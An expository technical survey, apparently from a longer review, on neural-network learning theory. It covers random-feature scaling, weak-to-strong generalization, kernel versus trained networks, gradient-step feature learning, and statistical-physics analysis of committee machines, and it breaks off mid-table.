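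Each feature appears abruptly, but the thresholds are spread out, so the total error falls smoothly as (n/dᵏ)^(−1+1/(2γ)) when γ is above 1/2. Setting 2γ = 1 + β gives a decay exponent of β/(1 + β), the same as for frozen features with noisy labels, because in both cases a component becomes worth learning when its share exceeds a noise level of order 1/n.

The layered method starts to improve with fewer examples than methods with frozen features. A kernel method that treats all input directions alike has to fit the target as a polynomial of degree 2k, which takes more than about d^(2k) examples. With d = 100 and k = 2, that means 100 million examples, compared with 10,000 for the layered method.

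In simulations with up to 800 input dimensions, the features appeared in the predicted order and near the predicted thresholds. But most of the published runs used γ = 0.4, for which the theory predicts a different curve from the power law. The proof for γ above 1/2 covers only a linear final step, and the learner is a layer-by-layer procedure that is given the target's structure in advance, not ordinary gradient descent.

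### A student that outperforms its teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They trained GPT-2, the teacher, on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4, the student, on those labels. GPT-4 was clearly more accurate than GPT-2. They reported the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a student that scores 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap.

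*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect requires neither pretraining nor a model like GPT-4. The teacher, unlike the error-free teachers of earlier sections, is a random-feature model with few features. Given unlimited data, it fits the true target as well as those features allow. The student has far more features, starts with its output weights at zero and trains by gradient descent on the teacher's outputs. If training continues indefinitely, a very wide student reproduces the teacher, including its mistakes, so the improvement depends on stopping early.

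A short calculation shows how large the improvement can be. Suppose the target is scaled so that its average square is 1, and the teacher's error is L. Because a least-squares fit is a projection, the teacher's output equals (1 − L) times the target plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target and has average square L(1 − L). The shrinkage of the target contributes L² to the error, and the remainder contributes the other L(1 − L).

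The remainder depends on which few features the teacher happened to have, and it is spread over many weak directions. If the target lies along strong directions, gradient descent learns it first. A student that stops after learning the target but before learning the remainder has an error of about L², where L is the teacher's error. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01, which recovers 90% of the gap.

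For ReLU features, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can fall as the teacher's error to the power 1.49, and measured an exponent of 1.85 in simulations. For linear features, they proved an exponent of 2 and measured 2.03. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives the same exponent of 2 for ReLU features when the inputs lie on a sphere and the target is made of polynomials of a single degree. The derivation assumes a form of Gaussian equivalence, but this is only a mild worry because the equivalence has held up best for squared error, the measure used here. The formulas also closely matched simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions.

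The student cannot do much better than this. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's, and Oliveira and Paquette found a lower limit of exactly L² in their formulas, whatever the activation function, data distribution or target. A student that starts from zero can only shrink the components of the teacher's output, so it cannot restore the missing part of the target. Multiplying the labels by 1/(1 − L) would restore it, but that requires knowing L.

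The limit applies to squared error. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies classification with a teacher whose labels are close to random guesses, and identifies conditions under which the student still becomes accurate. Shrinking an output does not change its sign, so a classifier can tolerate shrinkage that would make a regression inaccurate.

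### Targets with several parts and teachers with noisy data

The best stopping time depends on the target. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, the student learns the degree-k part of the teacher's output after a time of order d^(k+1). If the target is mostly of degree 2, with a small part of degree 4, a teacher with d³ features can learn the degree-2 part but not the degree-4 part. When the degree-4 part has a share of order 1/d, the teacher's error and the best student's error are both of order 1/d, so the student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

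A teacher with d⁵ features can learn both parts. But if the second part's share is of order d^−5, the student learns it only at about the point where it starts to copy the teacher's errors on the first part. The best student's error is then L^(5/3) instead of L².

Real teachers also learn from limited, noisy data. *Improved Scaling Laws* calculates the student's error in that case, with ridge penalties in place of early stopping. A teacher with almost no penalty fits all n directions its data allow. Noise keeps its error from falling however much data it has, but each direction contributes only about τ²/n. For β = 0.5, a student that learns only the first n^(2/3) directions picks up error of order n^(−1/3) from the teacher's noise, and the part of the target it misses adds error of the same order. The student's error therefore falls with the best exponent possible with true labels, even though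 the teacher's error does not fall.

The result is less surprising given that the teacher would have reached the same exponent by itself with the right penalty. No student can improve on the exponent of a well-tuned teacher, so the student here is correcting a poor choice of penalty. To improve the exponent, the student must always learn fewer directions than the teacher. If it has unlimited examples to label, this means the "strong" student must have fewer features than the teacher. In a second mechanism, the student does need more features than the teacher. This mechanism works even with noise-free labels, but only if β is larger than α.

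Simulations with 20,000 input dimensions agreed with the predicted exponents, and the formula also tracked students trained on MNIST. The proof controls the student's error only in absolute terms, so it establishes some of the exponents, while the others remain conjectures.

### Human supervisors

The teachers' mistakes in these models come from their random features or from noise in their data, and are spread over many weak directions. Human mistakes, by contrast, are often systematic. If graders share a misconception or prefer answers that sound confident, the same error recurs across many examples and may be as easy to learn as the task itself. The error would then lie along a strong direction, and a student would learn it even if training stopped early.

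The teacher's labels alone are also not enough to determine when to stop training, because the student's agreement with the teacher keeps improving throughout. Finding the best moment requires either some correct labels or knowledge of the target, and both are scarce when the task is beyond the supervisors. GPT-4 also had knowledge from pretraining that GPT-2 lacked, whereas the random-feature student differs from its teacher only in size and regularisation, and both learn the same fixed task.

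The most worrying case for human supervision is a task that people cannot judge at all. The nearest equivalent in these models is a part of the target that the teacher cannot represent, and the frozen-feature student gains almost nothing on that part. A student that learns its features can sometimes do better. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) pairs a linear teacher with a two-layer ReLU student whose first layer is trained. Each input contains an easy cue, a hard cue, or both, much as an image might show a dog's face, its tail, or both.

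The teacher can only guess when the hard cue appears alone. When both cues appear, it usually labels the image correctly by using the easy one, and the student learns the hard cue from these images too. With plenty of data, the student's test error falls almost to zero while it still disagrees with some of the teacher's labels. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, training the student until it agreed with every label brought its error back up to roughly the teacher's level. The method also needs enough images with both cues, so the teacher must recognise many of the hard-cue cases by an easier cue.

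## What frozen features cannot learn and what one or two training steps change

The ReLU student in Oh and colleagues' experiments learned the hard cue because training changed its first layer. Two theorems from 2019 quantify what a network loses when that layer stays frozen, and analyses since 2022 show how much of that a single gradient step can recover.

### One polynomial degree at a time

When n is proportional to d, random features fit only the linear part of a target. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved the general rule for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If the data are unlimited and the number of features N lies well between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, random features learn the target's polynomial part up to degree k, and the variance of the higher-degree part remains as error. The activation function must have non-zero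 Hermite coefficients up to degree k. The plain ReLU's third Hermite coefficient is zero, so the simulations used a ReLU shifted by a constant.

A function of d = 1,000 inputs can have 1,000 linear terms, 500,500 quadratic terms (all the xᵢ² and xᵢxⱼ) and about 167 million cubic terms. N features span at most N dimensions of the space of such functions. Because the frozen weights have no preferred direction, the features capture, on average, the same fraction of every purely quadratic target, at most about N/500,500. A model with 10,000 features, ten times the number of inputs, can therefore fit any linear function but, on average, at most about 2% of a purely quadratic one.

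The same limit applies to the number of examples. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input xᵢ, and for the usual kernels on a sphere each function depends only on x·xᵢ. These functions are random features with the training inputs in place of the random weights, so the theorem holds with n instead of N, however wide the network is. Kernel ridge regression reaches the limit, even when its penalty is so small that it fits the training labels almost exactly.

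Depth does not help a lazy network here. An infinitely wide, fully connected network with lazy training also has a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, whatever its depth, so it needs on the order of d³ examples to predict x₁³ − 3x₁ better than a constant would. Ghorbani and colleagues also studied two-layer networks whose incoming weights move only slightly. Each hidden unit then contributes d adjustable weights instead of one, so N units reach degree k + 1 rather than k. With the same number of adjustable weights, these networks and random features reach the same degree.

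In simulations with 20 to 100 input dimensions, random features did no better than a constant on a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the rest. The model whose weights move only slightly failed in the same way on a cubic target, the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. Ghorbani and colleagues then drew the incoming weights along the coordinate axes, which requires knowing the target, and refitted only the output weights. The error on the cubic fell well below that of a constant. A two-layer network can therefore represent the cubic easily, and the earlier model failed because its weights pointed in unhelpful directions.

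Real inputs may be easier for frozen features than inputs drawn from a sphere. Ghorbani and colleagues expect that if the data lie close to a subspace, its dimension matters more than d. By the estimate mentioned earlier, CIFAR10 photographs vary in only about 35 dimensions. A function of 35 variables has fewer than 8,000 cubic terms, far fewer than the data set's 50,000 training images. This count is rough because the photographs form a curved set, not a subspace, but their low dimension may be one reason frozen features do better on images than the theorem suggests.

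### The cost of learning one neuron

A single hidden unit, σ(w*·x), is about the simplest nonlinear target. One trained unit can represent it exactly, and Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent finds the right weights efficiently. For a ReLU target with w* of length 1, random features leave 27% of the variance unexplained when the number of features N is between d and d², and 3.3% when N is between d² and d³. With d = 1,000, reducing the unexplained variance from 27% to 3.3% takes at least half a million features, although the target has only a thousand weights.

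In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved a limit on how well features chosen independently of the target can approximate a single ReLU unit. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and the unit has a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of at most about 6d⁴. An average squared error below 1/50 requires the number of features times the largest output weight to grow exponentially with d. The limit applies to almost any kind of feature, including the outputs of deep networks with random weights.

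The proof builds a wave along a direction w by summing about 6d² ReLU units that share this direction and have evenly spaced biases and alternating signs. For a randomly chosen w, the wave is almost uncorrelated with any fixed function. A sum of features with moderate weights is therefore also almost uncorrelated with the wave and cannot approximate it. If the features could approximate every one of the ReLU units, adding those approximations would approximate the wave, so the features must fail on at least one unit.

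Yehudai and Shamir suspected that the condition on the output weights was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, removed it and showed that the number of features alone must be exponential. Parities illustrate their method. A parity is the product of a chosen subset of d inputs, each +1 or −1. There are 2ᵈ parities, all uncorrelated, so N features capture at most a fraction N/2ᵈ of a parity's variance, averaged over all parities. The bound also limits the number of examples, because a kernel method trained on n examples uses only n functions.

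The single-neuron theorem concerns nearly exact fitting, so it is less restrictive than it sounds. With weights of length d³, the target's variance is of order d⁶ unless the bias is extreme. For d = 100, a squared error of 1/50 is then less than one part in ten trillion of the variance. The theorem is therefore compatible with d² to d³ features capturing 97% of a ReLU. Because the ReLU has a sharp corner, its high-degree parts shrink slowly, and fitting each further degree multiplies the number of features needed by a factor that grows with d. That number stays manageable for moderate accuracy but becomes impractical for extreme accuracy.

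Exponential bounds are also much harder to prove for the share of inputs misclassified than for squared error. Kamath and colleagues show that proving such a bound on misclassification for an explicit set of targets would settle a long-standing question about how large certain simple circuits must be. They also prove a weaker result for classification. If the label is one of the d inputs and the learner doesn't know which, a direct search needs about log d examples, while a linear classifier on any fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to d.

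A trained network can overcome these limits when the target depends on only a few directions. If there are r directions, the network has to learn about rd weights and a function of r variables, and its first layer can align with those directions during training. If the target is a quadratic with half a million unrelated coefficients, training the first layer does not reduce the number of examples in this way, because any method needs enough examples to determine the coefficients. Even if a small network can represent the target, training must still find the right weights, and in 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general proof that gradient descent does so when there are several directions.

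### Lazy and trained networks on images

Researchers compare lazy and ordinary training on real tasks using the same kind of derivative features as Wei and colleagues, calculated before training starts. The corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. They argue that this is a better comparison than accuracy at one data size, because the ranking can change with the size chosen and published results disagree. Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in realistic images made by a generative model, and they trained a convolutional network and its two kernels with the same optimiser and settings.

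| Model | Exponent of the error | Ten times the data divides the error by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 2.0 |
| NTK of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 1.6 |
| NTK of the actual network | 0.185 | 1.5 |

With these exponents, a thousand times more data would divide the error by about 8, 4 and 4. The trained network kept its advantage when the width varied from 16 to 1,024 channels, when the learning rate was three times higher or ten times lower, and when training ran without early stopping. Its exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.34.

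With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as the network became wider, then rose toward that of the infinitely wide kernel. The rise was clearer on photographs of house numbers, where the experimenters could train networks with up to 4,096 channels and used only 1,000 images. They had scaled the weights so that an infinitely wide network would be lazy, but other scalings allow features to change at any width. With random features, by contrast, increasing the width beyond the interpolation threshold always helps.

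Vyas and colleagues also took the kernel from networks that had finished training. When they fitted this kernel to 500 images, its accuracy kept improving as the network's own training set grew from 1,000 to about a million images. But a kernel taken after training on a fixed number of images still had a worse exponent than the network. The network keeps improving its features as it gets new data, while the kernel's features are fixed once it is extracted.

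### Fine-tuning language models

Frozen features compete best when data are scarce or the network is already good at the task. Both conditions hold when people adapt a pretrained language model with a few labelled examples. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million weights, with regression on its NTK. It covers 14 text classification tasks and uses prompts to turn each one into filling in a blank, for example with "great" or "terrible" after a film review. The table gives test accuracy for four of the tasks.

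| Task | Examples per class | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 16 | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentiment (MR) | 16 | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 16 | 80.3% | 56.0% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 64 | 77.3% | 65.5% |

Malladi and colleagues reported that the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy on 12 of the 14 tasks. Even equal accuracy wouldn't prove that fine-tuning is lazy, so they also checked whether a linear approximation reproduced the fine-tuned model's behaviour and whether the kernel stayed much the same. Eight tasks passed both tests. The thresholds were loose, however. To pass the first test, the linear approximation had to achieve only half of fine-tuning's improvement.

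Without a prompt, the kernel fell behind fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was about 3. Malladi and colleagues prove, for very wide models, that fine-tuning is lazy if the prompt makes the task a special case of what the model learned in pretraining. The model is then nearly right from the start, so its weights need to move very little. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which may be why the kernel did so badly there.

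In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuning lazier by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned the same model with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of strength 10 cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and left accuracy at about 79.6%. The gap between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation shrank much less, from 1.47 to 1.12. On SST-2, weak penalties widened the gap and stronger ones narrowed it. The paper's title is therefore too strong, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning is not always close to linear.

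These results are good evidence that small adaptations of one fairly small model are often nearly lazy. They reveal little about how the model first became useful, because the frozen features in these comparisons came from a long pretraining that changed every layer.

### One large gradient step

Fully training the first layer is hard to analyse, but a single gradient step is not. Two 2022 papers, one by Jimmy Ba and colleagues and the other by Alex Damian and colleagues, introduced a procedure that starts with N random features and takes one gradient step on the incoming weights while the output weights stay fixed. It then freezes the new incoming weights and refits the output weights, for example by ridge regression.

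It is convenient to absorb the factor 1/√d into the incoming weights, so that each wⱼ starts with a length of about 1. The output weights aⱼ start at random values of order 1/√N. A step of size η then adds to wⱼ the vector

ηaⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. (For squared error, the label yᵢ should have the network's current output subtracted from it, but the analyses choose a starting point or a loss for which this makes no real difference.) The slope varies between units and examples, and its average for Gaussian inputs is the linear Hermite coefficient μ₁. Putting the average in its place gives

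new wⱼ ≈ wⱼ + ημ₁aⱼβ̂, where β̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Every unit moves along the same line, by an amount that depends on its output weight, so the step adds a rank-one matrix to the first layer. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, restate Ba and colleagues' result that the rest of the step is negligible when n, N and d grow in proportion and η is of lower order than √N.

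The vector β̂ is an average of the inputs weighted by their labels, so it points partly towards the directions that matter. For a target that depends only on w*·x, with w* of length 1, its component along w* approaches the target's linear Hermite coefficient c. The rest of β̂ is noise with a squared length of about (d/n)E[y²], which gives a cosine between β̂ and w* of

c / √(c² + (d/n)E[y²]).

An earlier simulation of random features used the target x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2, for which c = 1 and E[y²] = 1.5. For this target, the cosine is 0.82 with three examples per dimension and 0.93 with ten. An untrained weight vector has a cosine of about 0.03 when d = 1,000.

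### Why the step must be large

A good direction helps only if the refitted output weights can build nonlinear functions of it. The training step changes the weighted sum in unit j by ημ₁aⱼ(β̂·x), which is of order η/√N. Expanding σ in powers of this change gives the new features β̂·x, (β̂·x)², (β̂·x)³ and so on, if σ has parts of those degrees. The term with power ℓ is only of order (η/√N)^ℓ in each unit, but all the units share it, so it stands out from the randomness of the original features once η exceeds N^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ)).

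| Step size above | For N = 10,000 | New feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | β̂·x |
| N^(1/4) | 10 | (β̂·x)² |
| N^(1/3) | 22 | (β̂·x)³ |
| N^(3/8) | 32 | (β̂·x)⁴ |

In 2024 Moniri and colleagues found that the training and test errors change behaviour at exactly these step sizes, with Gaussian equivalence breaking down further at each one. A step smaller than N^(1/4) adds only a linear function, which random features could already represent. Such a step may help estimate the linear part of the target, but the nonlinear part still acts as noise.

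A larger step lets the network learn some of the target's nonlinear part. In the example above, the best quadratic function of β̂·x alone captures a share of the target's quadratic part equal to the fourth power of the cosine, which is 44% with three examples per dimension and 76% with ten. Frozen features capture none of the quadratic part for any n proportional to d.

When η is of order √N, the part of the gradient that the rank-one formula omits becomes as large as the initial weights. Hugo Cui and colleagues showed in 2024 that this remainder then acts like independent noise, so it mainly increases the variance of the untrained part of the weights.

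### Directions the first step misses

The direction β̂ depends only on the linear part of the target. For the targets x₁² − 1 and x₁³ − 3x₁, the average of y times x₁ is zero, so β̂ is pure noise. The step then moves the weights in a useless direction, however large η is. Yatin Dandi and colleagues found in 2023 that a single step needs on the order of d^κ examples to learn such a target, where κ, the information exponent, is the degree of the target's lowest non-zero Hermite part.

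Targets that depend on several directions cause another problem, because β̂ is a single vector. If a committee machine produces the labels, β̂ points towards the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. All the student's units then move along that one line, so none can specialise. Dandi and colleagues showed that one step cannot learn more than one direction when n is proportional to d.

For the target x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, also from the earlier simulation, the step turns the weights towards x₁ but not towards x₂, because the average of y times x₂ is zero.

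### What a second step adds

Moniri and Hassani calculated what happens when the first layer takes another step, with N, n and d again in proportion and the output weights still at their initial values. The slopes σ′ now depend on β̂·x, because the first step has shifted every unit's weighted sum. Expanding them in powers gives a series of directions instead of one:

v_q = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (β̂·xᵢ)^q xᵢ, for q = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

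The direction v₀ has the same form as β̂, and the others are new. The contribution of v_q to the weights has a size of order η₂(η₁/√N)^q, where η₁ and η₂ are the two step sizes, and it matters only if this is at least of order 1. If η₁ = N^α₁ and η₂ = N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the number of new directions is

α₂ / (1/2 − α₁), rounded down,

up to a maximum set by the degree of the activation function, which they assume to be a polynomial. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, there are none. Two steps on the same examples are then equivalent to a single step of size η₁ + η₂.

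For the target x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, these formulas show how learning x₁ in the first step lets the network learn x₂ in the second. After the first step, β̂·x is roughly x₁ plus noise, so v₁ weights each example by its label times x₁. The average of y·x₁·x₂ is 1/√2, which gives v₁ a component along x₂. The second step can therefore turn the weights towards x₂ if α₁ + α₂ is at least 1/2 and σ has a quadratic part.

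For x₁³ − 3x₁, the outcome depends on whether the second step uses new examples. With a fresh batch, β̂ is noise that has nothing to do with the new inputs, and every v_q has an average component of zero along x₁. Moniri and Hassani prove this for any target that is a sum of functions of separate perpendicular directions: fresh examples do not reveal a direction whose function has no linear part. (The target x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 is such a sum, with the directions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and both of its functions have a linear part.)

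With the same batch, β̂·xᵢ depends on example i's own label, because β̂ includes the term yᵢxᵢ/n, whose product with xᵢ is about (d/n)yᵢ. The direction v₂ therefore includes an average of (d/n)²yᵢ³xᵢ. Cubing the label creates a linear part that the label itself lacks. For y = x₁³ − 3x₁, the average of x₁y³ is 324, so the component of v₂ along x₁ approaches 324(d/n)². The direction v₁ does not help, because it contains the square of the label, which is the same for x₁ and −x₁. The step sizes must therefore be large enough for two new directions.

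A simulation with d = 14,000, n = 40,000, N = 20,000 and the tanh activation agreed with this account. The target was the same cubic along a random direction, and the step sizes were N^0.3 and N^0.4, or about 20 and 53. The first layer had one unusually large singular value after the first step and two after the second. The singular vector for the second of these aligned with the target's direction when examples were reused, but not when they were fresh.

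The second step thus benefits from the first step's partial memorisation of the labels, an effect that fades as n/d grows. Others had found that reusing examples helps networks with few hidden units, and Moniri and Hassani's calculation extends this finding to networks whose width grows with d. They calculate only how the weights align with the target and give no formula for the test error after the output weights are refitted.

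## The committee machine with an optimal learner

One gradient step moves every hidden unit along the same line, so it cannot reveal that more than one teacher unit produced the labels. For the committee machine, physicists calculated what the best possible learner can do, which gives the number of examples any method would need to tell the teacher units apart.

### A majority vote and its best student

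In the classic version, each hidden unit outputs only a sign, and so does the whole network:

y = sign[ sign(w₁*·x/√d) + … + sign(w_K*·x/√d) ].

The K units vote on each input and the majority decides, so K is usually odd. K stays fixed while d and n grow at a constant ratio α = n/d. A 2002 review, *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, explains that physicists fix the output weights at 1 because, when K is far smaller than d, a few adjustable output weights should matter little compared with the Kd incoming weights.

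The teacher is a committee machine with random incoming weights. The student is given this form, the value of K and the distribution of the weights, but not their actual values. The posterior is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each possible setting of the weights given the n examples. If the labels have no noise, the posterior is zero for every setting that gets a training label wrong. For a new input, the Bayes-optimal learner predicts the average label over the posterior. This average lies between −1 and 1, and no other prediction has a lower mean squared error.

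Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, use half of this mean squared error as the test error. A learner that always answers 0 has a test error of 0.5 when K is odd. The optimal learner's test error equals the share of new inputs that a network drawn at random from the posterior would label incorrectly. No training method can achieve a lower test error than the optimal learner.

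Optimality also simplifies the theory. Given the data, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a network drawn from the posterior. Two networks drawn from the posterior therefore overlap with each other as much as either does with the teacher, so a single K × K overlap matrix q describes both kinds of overlap. For the same reason, replica symmetry holds for this learner.

### Two small problems joined by a matrix

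Aubin and colleagues credit Schwarze with the first replica calculation of this kind for the committee machine, in 1993. The calculation reduces a problem with Kd unknown weights to two problems with K unknowns each.

The first small problem concerns a single input coordinate, such as one pixel. Each teacher unit has one weight for that coordinate, and the student has to estimate these K weights from noisy observations. A K × K matrix r sets the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The second problem concerns a single example. The student starts with part of each of the K weighted sums wₖ*·x/√d and has to estimate the rest from the label. q determines how large the known part is.

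The solution to each problem is an input to the other. The better the student knows the weights, the more it can learn from each label, and α labels per dimension together provide the signal r. A stronger signal improves the estimates of the weights and so increases q. With one unit and Gaussian weights, for example, the first problem gives q = r/(1 + r), so a signal as strong as the noise produces an overlap of one half.

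The solution is a pair of matrices q and r that satisfies both problems at once. If several pairs do, the one with the highest free entropy describes the optimal learner. The free entropy is 1/d times the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant. It equals a term from the first problem plus α times a term from the second, minus half the trace of rq. With Gaussian inputs, the overlaps in q determine the test error.

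### The proof and its missing step

Twenty-five years after Schwarze's calculation, Aubin and colleagues proved the formula under one technical assumption. Their method, adaptive interpolation, connects the full problem to the two small problems by a continuous path. At the start of the path, the student receives only the real labels. Along the path, the labels depend less on the real weights, while the student receives observations of those weights with less and less noise. At the end, only the small problems remain. One can calculate how the free entropy changes along the path, apart from an error term that vanishes if the overlap matrix barely fluctuates.

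Barbier (2019), in *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference*, showed that these fluctuations vanish for Bayes-optimal learners after a small perturbation of the problem. To use this result, Aubin and colleagues average over many slightly different starting points, and the path must never squeeze those points together. This follows if two sums of derivatives are never negative. They proved this for one sum and assumed it for the other. In effect, they assume that giving the student more information about the hidden sums does not lower the overlaps, once the effects on matching entries of the matrices are added up. This holds for K = 1, where there is only one entry and extra information cannot lower it. For larger K, the assumption is plausible but unproved.

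Aubin's 2020 thesis, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, restates the theorem with the same assumption. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025) extends the result to models of sequences and also keeps assumptions from the 2018 proof, which it attributes to the limits of adaptive interpolation. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) also cites two 2020 papers for the theorem, one by Barbier and Reeves and one by Reeves alone. It doesn't discuss the assumption, and the only condition it does discuss is that the student must receive an infinitesimal hint about the teacher's weights. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has a complete proof for the committee machine.

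The hint is harmless because swapping two teacher units changes no label, so the student could not infer their order without a hint.

### Telling two units apart

The simplest case has K = 2. The vote can now tie, and the label is then 0. Take w₁* and w₂* to be orthogonal, as random weight vectors nearly are, with length 1 after absorbing the factor 1/√d. Define

s = (w₁* + w₂*)·x/√2 and t = (w₁* − w₂*)·x/√2,

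which are independent standard Gaussian variables. The two units agree exactly when |s| is larger than |t|. The label is therefore the sign of s if |s| > |t|, and 0 otherwise.

The labels reveal the sign of s but never the sign of t, because swapping the teacher units turns t into −t. With few examples, the student learns only about the sum w₁* + w₂*, and both of its units point that way. The sum has length √2, so a unit that points exactly along it has an overlap of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each teacher once its own length is scaled to 1. (The Bayes-optimal estimate is a shorter vector, at most half the sum, because the student averages over the two teachers that its unit might correspond to.)

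A student that knows only the sum s can still predict the output fairly well. Given s, the units agree with some probability p, and the best prediction is p times the sign of s, which has a mean squared error of p(1 − p). Since |s| and |t| have the same distribution, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the test error averages 1/12, or 0.083, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.

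To do better, the student has to learn the direction w₁* − w₂* from the pattern of ties. Suppose its estimate leans very slightly one way or the other along this direction. The ties then provide a little evidence for the lean, in proportion to its size. If α is small, this evidence is too weak to sustain the lean, which dies out. If α is large enough, the lean grows and the student specialises, meaning that each of its units matches one teacher unit better than the other. For Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues find that specialisation begins at α ≈ 2.04. The difference between the overlaps grows gradually from zero at this point, but beyond it the error falls quickly to low values. A student that knew the sum from the start could begin to specialise at about 1.4 examples per dimension, so the student uses much of its data to learn the sum well enough to interpret the ties.

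Specialisation requires nonlinear hidden units. If the units were linear, the labels would depend on the teacher's weights only through their sum, so no amount of data could distinguish the weights of individual units. Gabrié and colleagues note that a committee machine below the threshold behaves no differently from a linear model such as a single perceptron.

### From a gradual to an abrupt transition

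With three or more units, the transition can become abrupt. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr showed this in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) for a committee of K units with the smooth activation function erf(z/√2), whose output is the sum of the units divided by √K. They studied a student whose weights are drawn at random with probability proportional to e^(−βE), where E is the total training loss, rather than the Bayes-optimal student. Here 1/β acts as a temperature, and raising it makes training noisier.

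They took the limit of very high temperature and let the number of examples grow as 1/β to compensate. Training and test error then coincide, and the calculation needs no replicas. The student settles where

(βn/d) × test error − entropy

is smallest. The entropy is the logarithm, per input dimension, of the volume of weight settings with given overlaps. Specialised students have a lower error, but there are far fewer of them, so they win only when there are enough examples. The table gives the thresholds as values of βn/(dK), the number of examples per adjustable weight multiplied by β.

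| Hidden units K | Specialised state appears | It becomes the preferred state | Unspecialised state stops being stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Very large | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

With five units, a student can remain unspecialised over some range even though a better state exists, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. When the student does specialise, its error drops suddenly.

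The difference comes from symmetry. Let R be the overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit and S its overlap with each of the others. With two units, exchanging R and S only changes which teacher unit counts as the student unit's own, so solutions with R > S and R < S are equally good. R − S can then grow smoothly from zero. With three or more units, this symmetry is absent because matching one teacher unit is not equivalent to matching all the others.

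Biehl and colleagues tested the theory by simulating networks with d = 50 inputs and two or four hidden units at β = 0.8, a moderate temperature. The overlaps showed the predicted change from unspecialised to specialised students. The test was qualitative because the theory is exact only as β approaches zero.

Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik then used the replica method in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* to cover every temperature when K is large. The transition remained abrupt. In the limit of error-free training, the test error drops from 1/3 − 1/π (about 0.015) to zero at n = Kd, which is one example per adjustable weight. Each smooth, noise-free output gives the student an exact equation for the weights, and Kd equations are enough to determine Kd unknowns. A committee of sign units with continuous weights never reaches zero error at any finite α, because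 each output gives the student at most one bit.

In simulations with d = 150 and K = 10, stochastic gradient descent went through long periods in which the training and test errors were almost constant. For small enough learning rates, these pairs of errors lay close to the curve predicted by the same theory.

### What a fast algorithm achieves

Averaging over the posterior directly would mean considering every possible setting of Kd weights. Approximate message passing (AMP) tries to reach the same answer by repeating four steps:

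1. For each training example, it estimates the K weighted sums from the current estimates of the weights. It then subtracts a correction for the effect that this example had on those estimates one round earlier, which would otherwise count as new evidence.
2. It uses the label and the second small problem to calculate how the sums should change.
3. For each input coordinate, it collects this evidence from all n examples.
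4. It solves the first small problem to turn the evidence into new estimates of that coordinate's K weights.

Each round takes on the order of nd operations. When d is large, the overlap between AMP's estimate and the teacher follows a recursion known as state evolution, in which q determines r through the second small problem and r determines the next q through the first. The optimal solution satisfies the same two equations. If they have only one stable solution, AMP finds it and is optimal. If they have several, AMP converges to the one reached from an uninformed start, which may not be the best.

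With two units and Gaussian weights, AMP is optimal. Averages over ten runs with d = 10,000 agreed very well with state evolution. A gap appears when every weight is +1 or −1:

| Learner, K = 2, weights ±1 | Specialises at α | Reaches zero error at α |
| --- | --- | --- |
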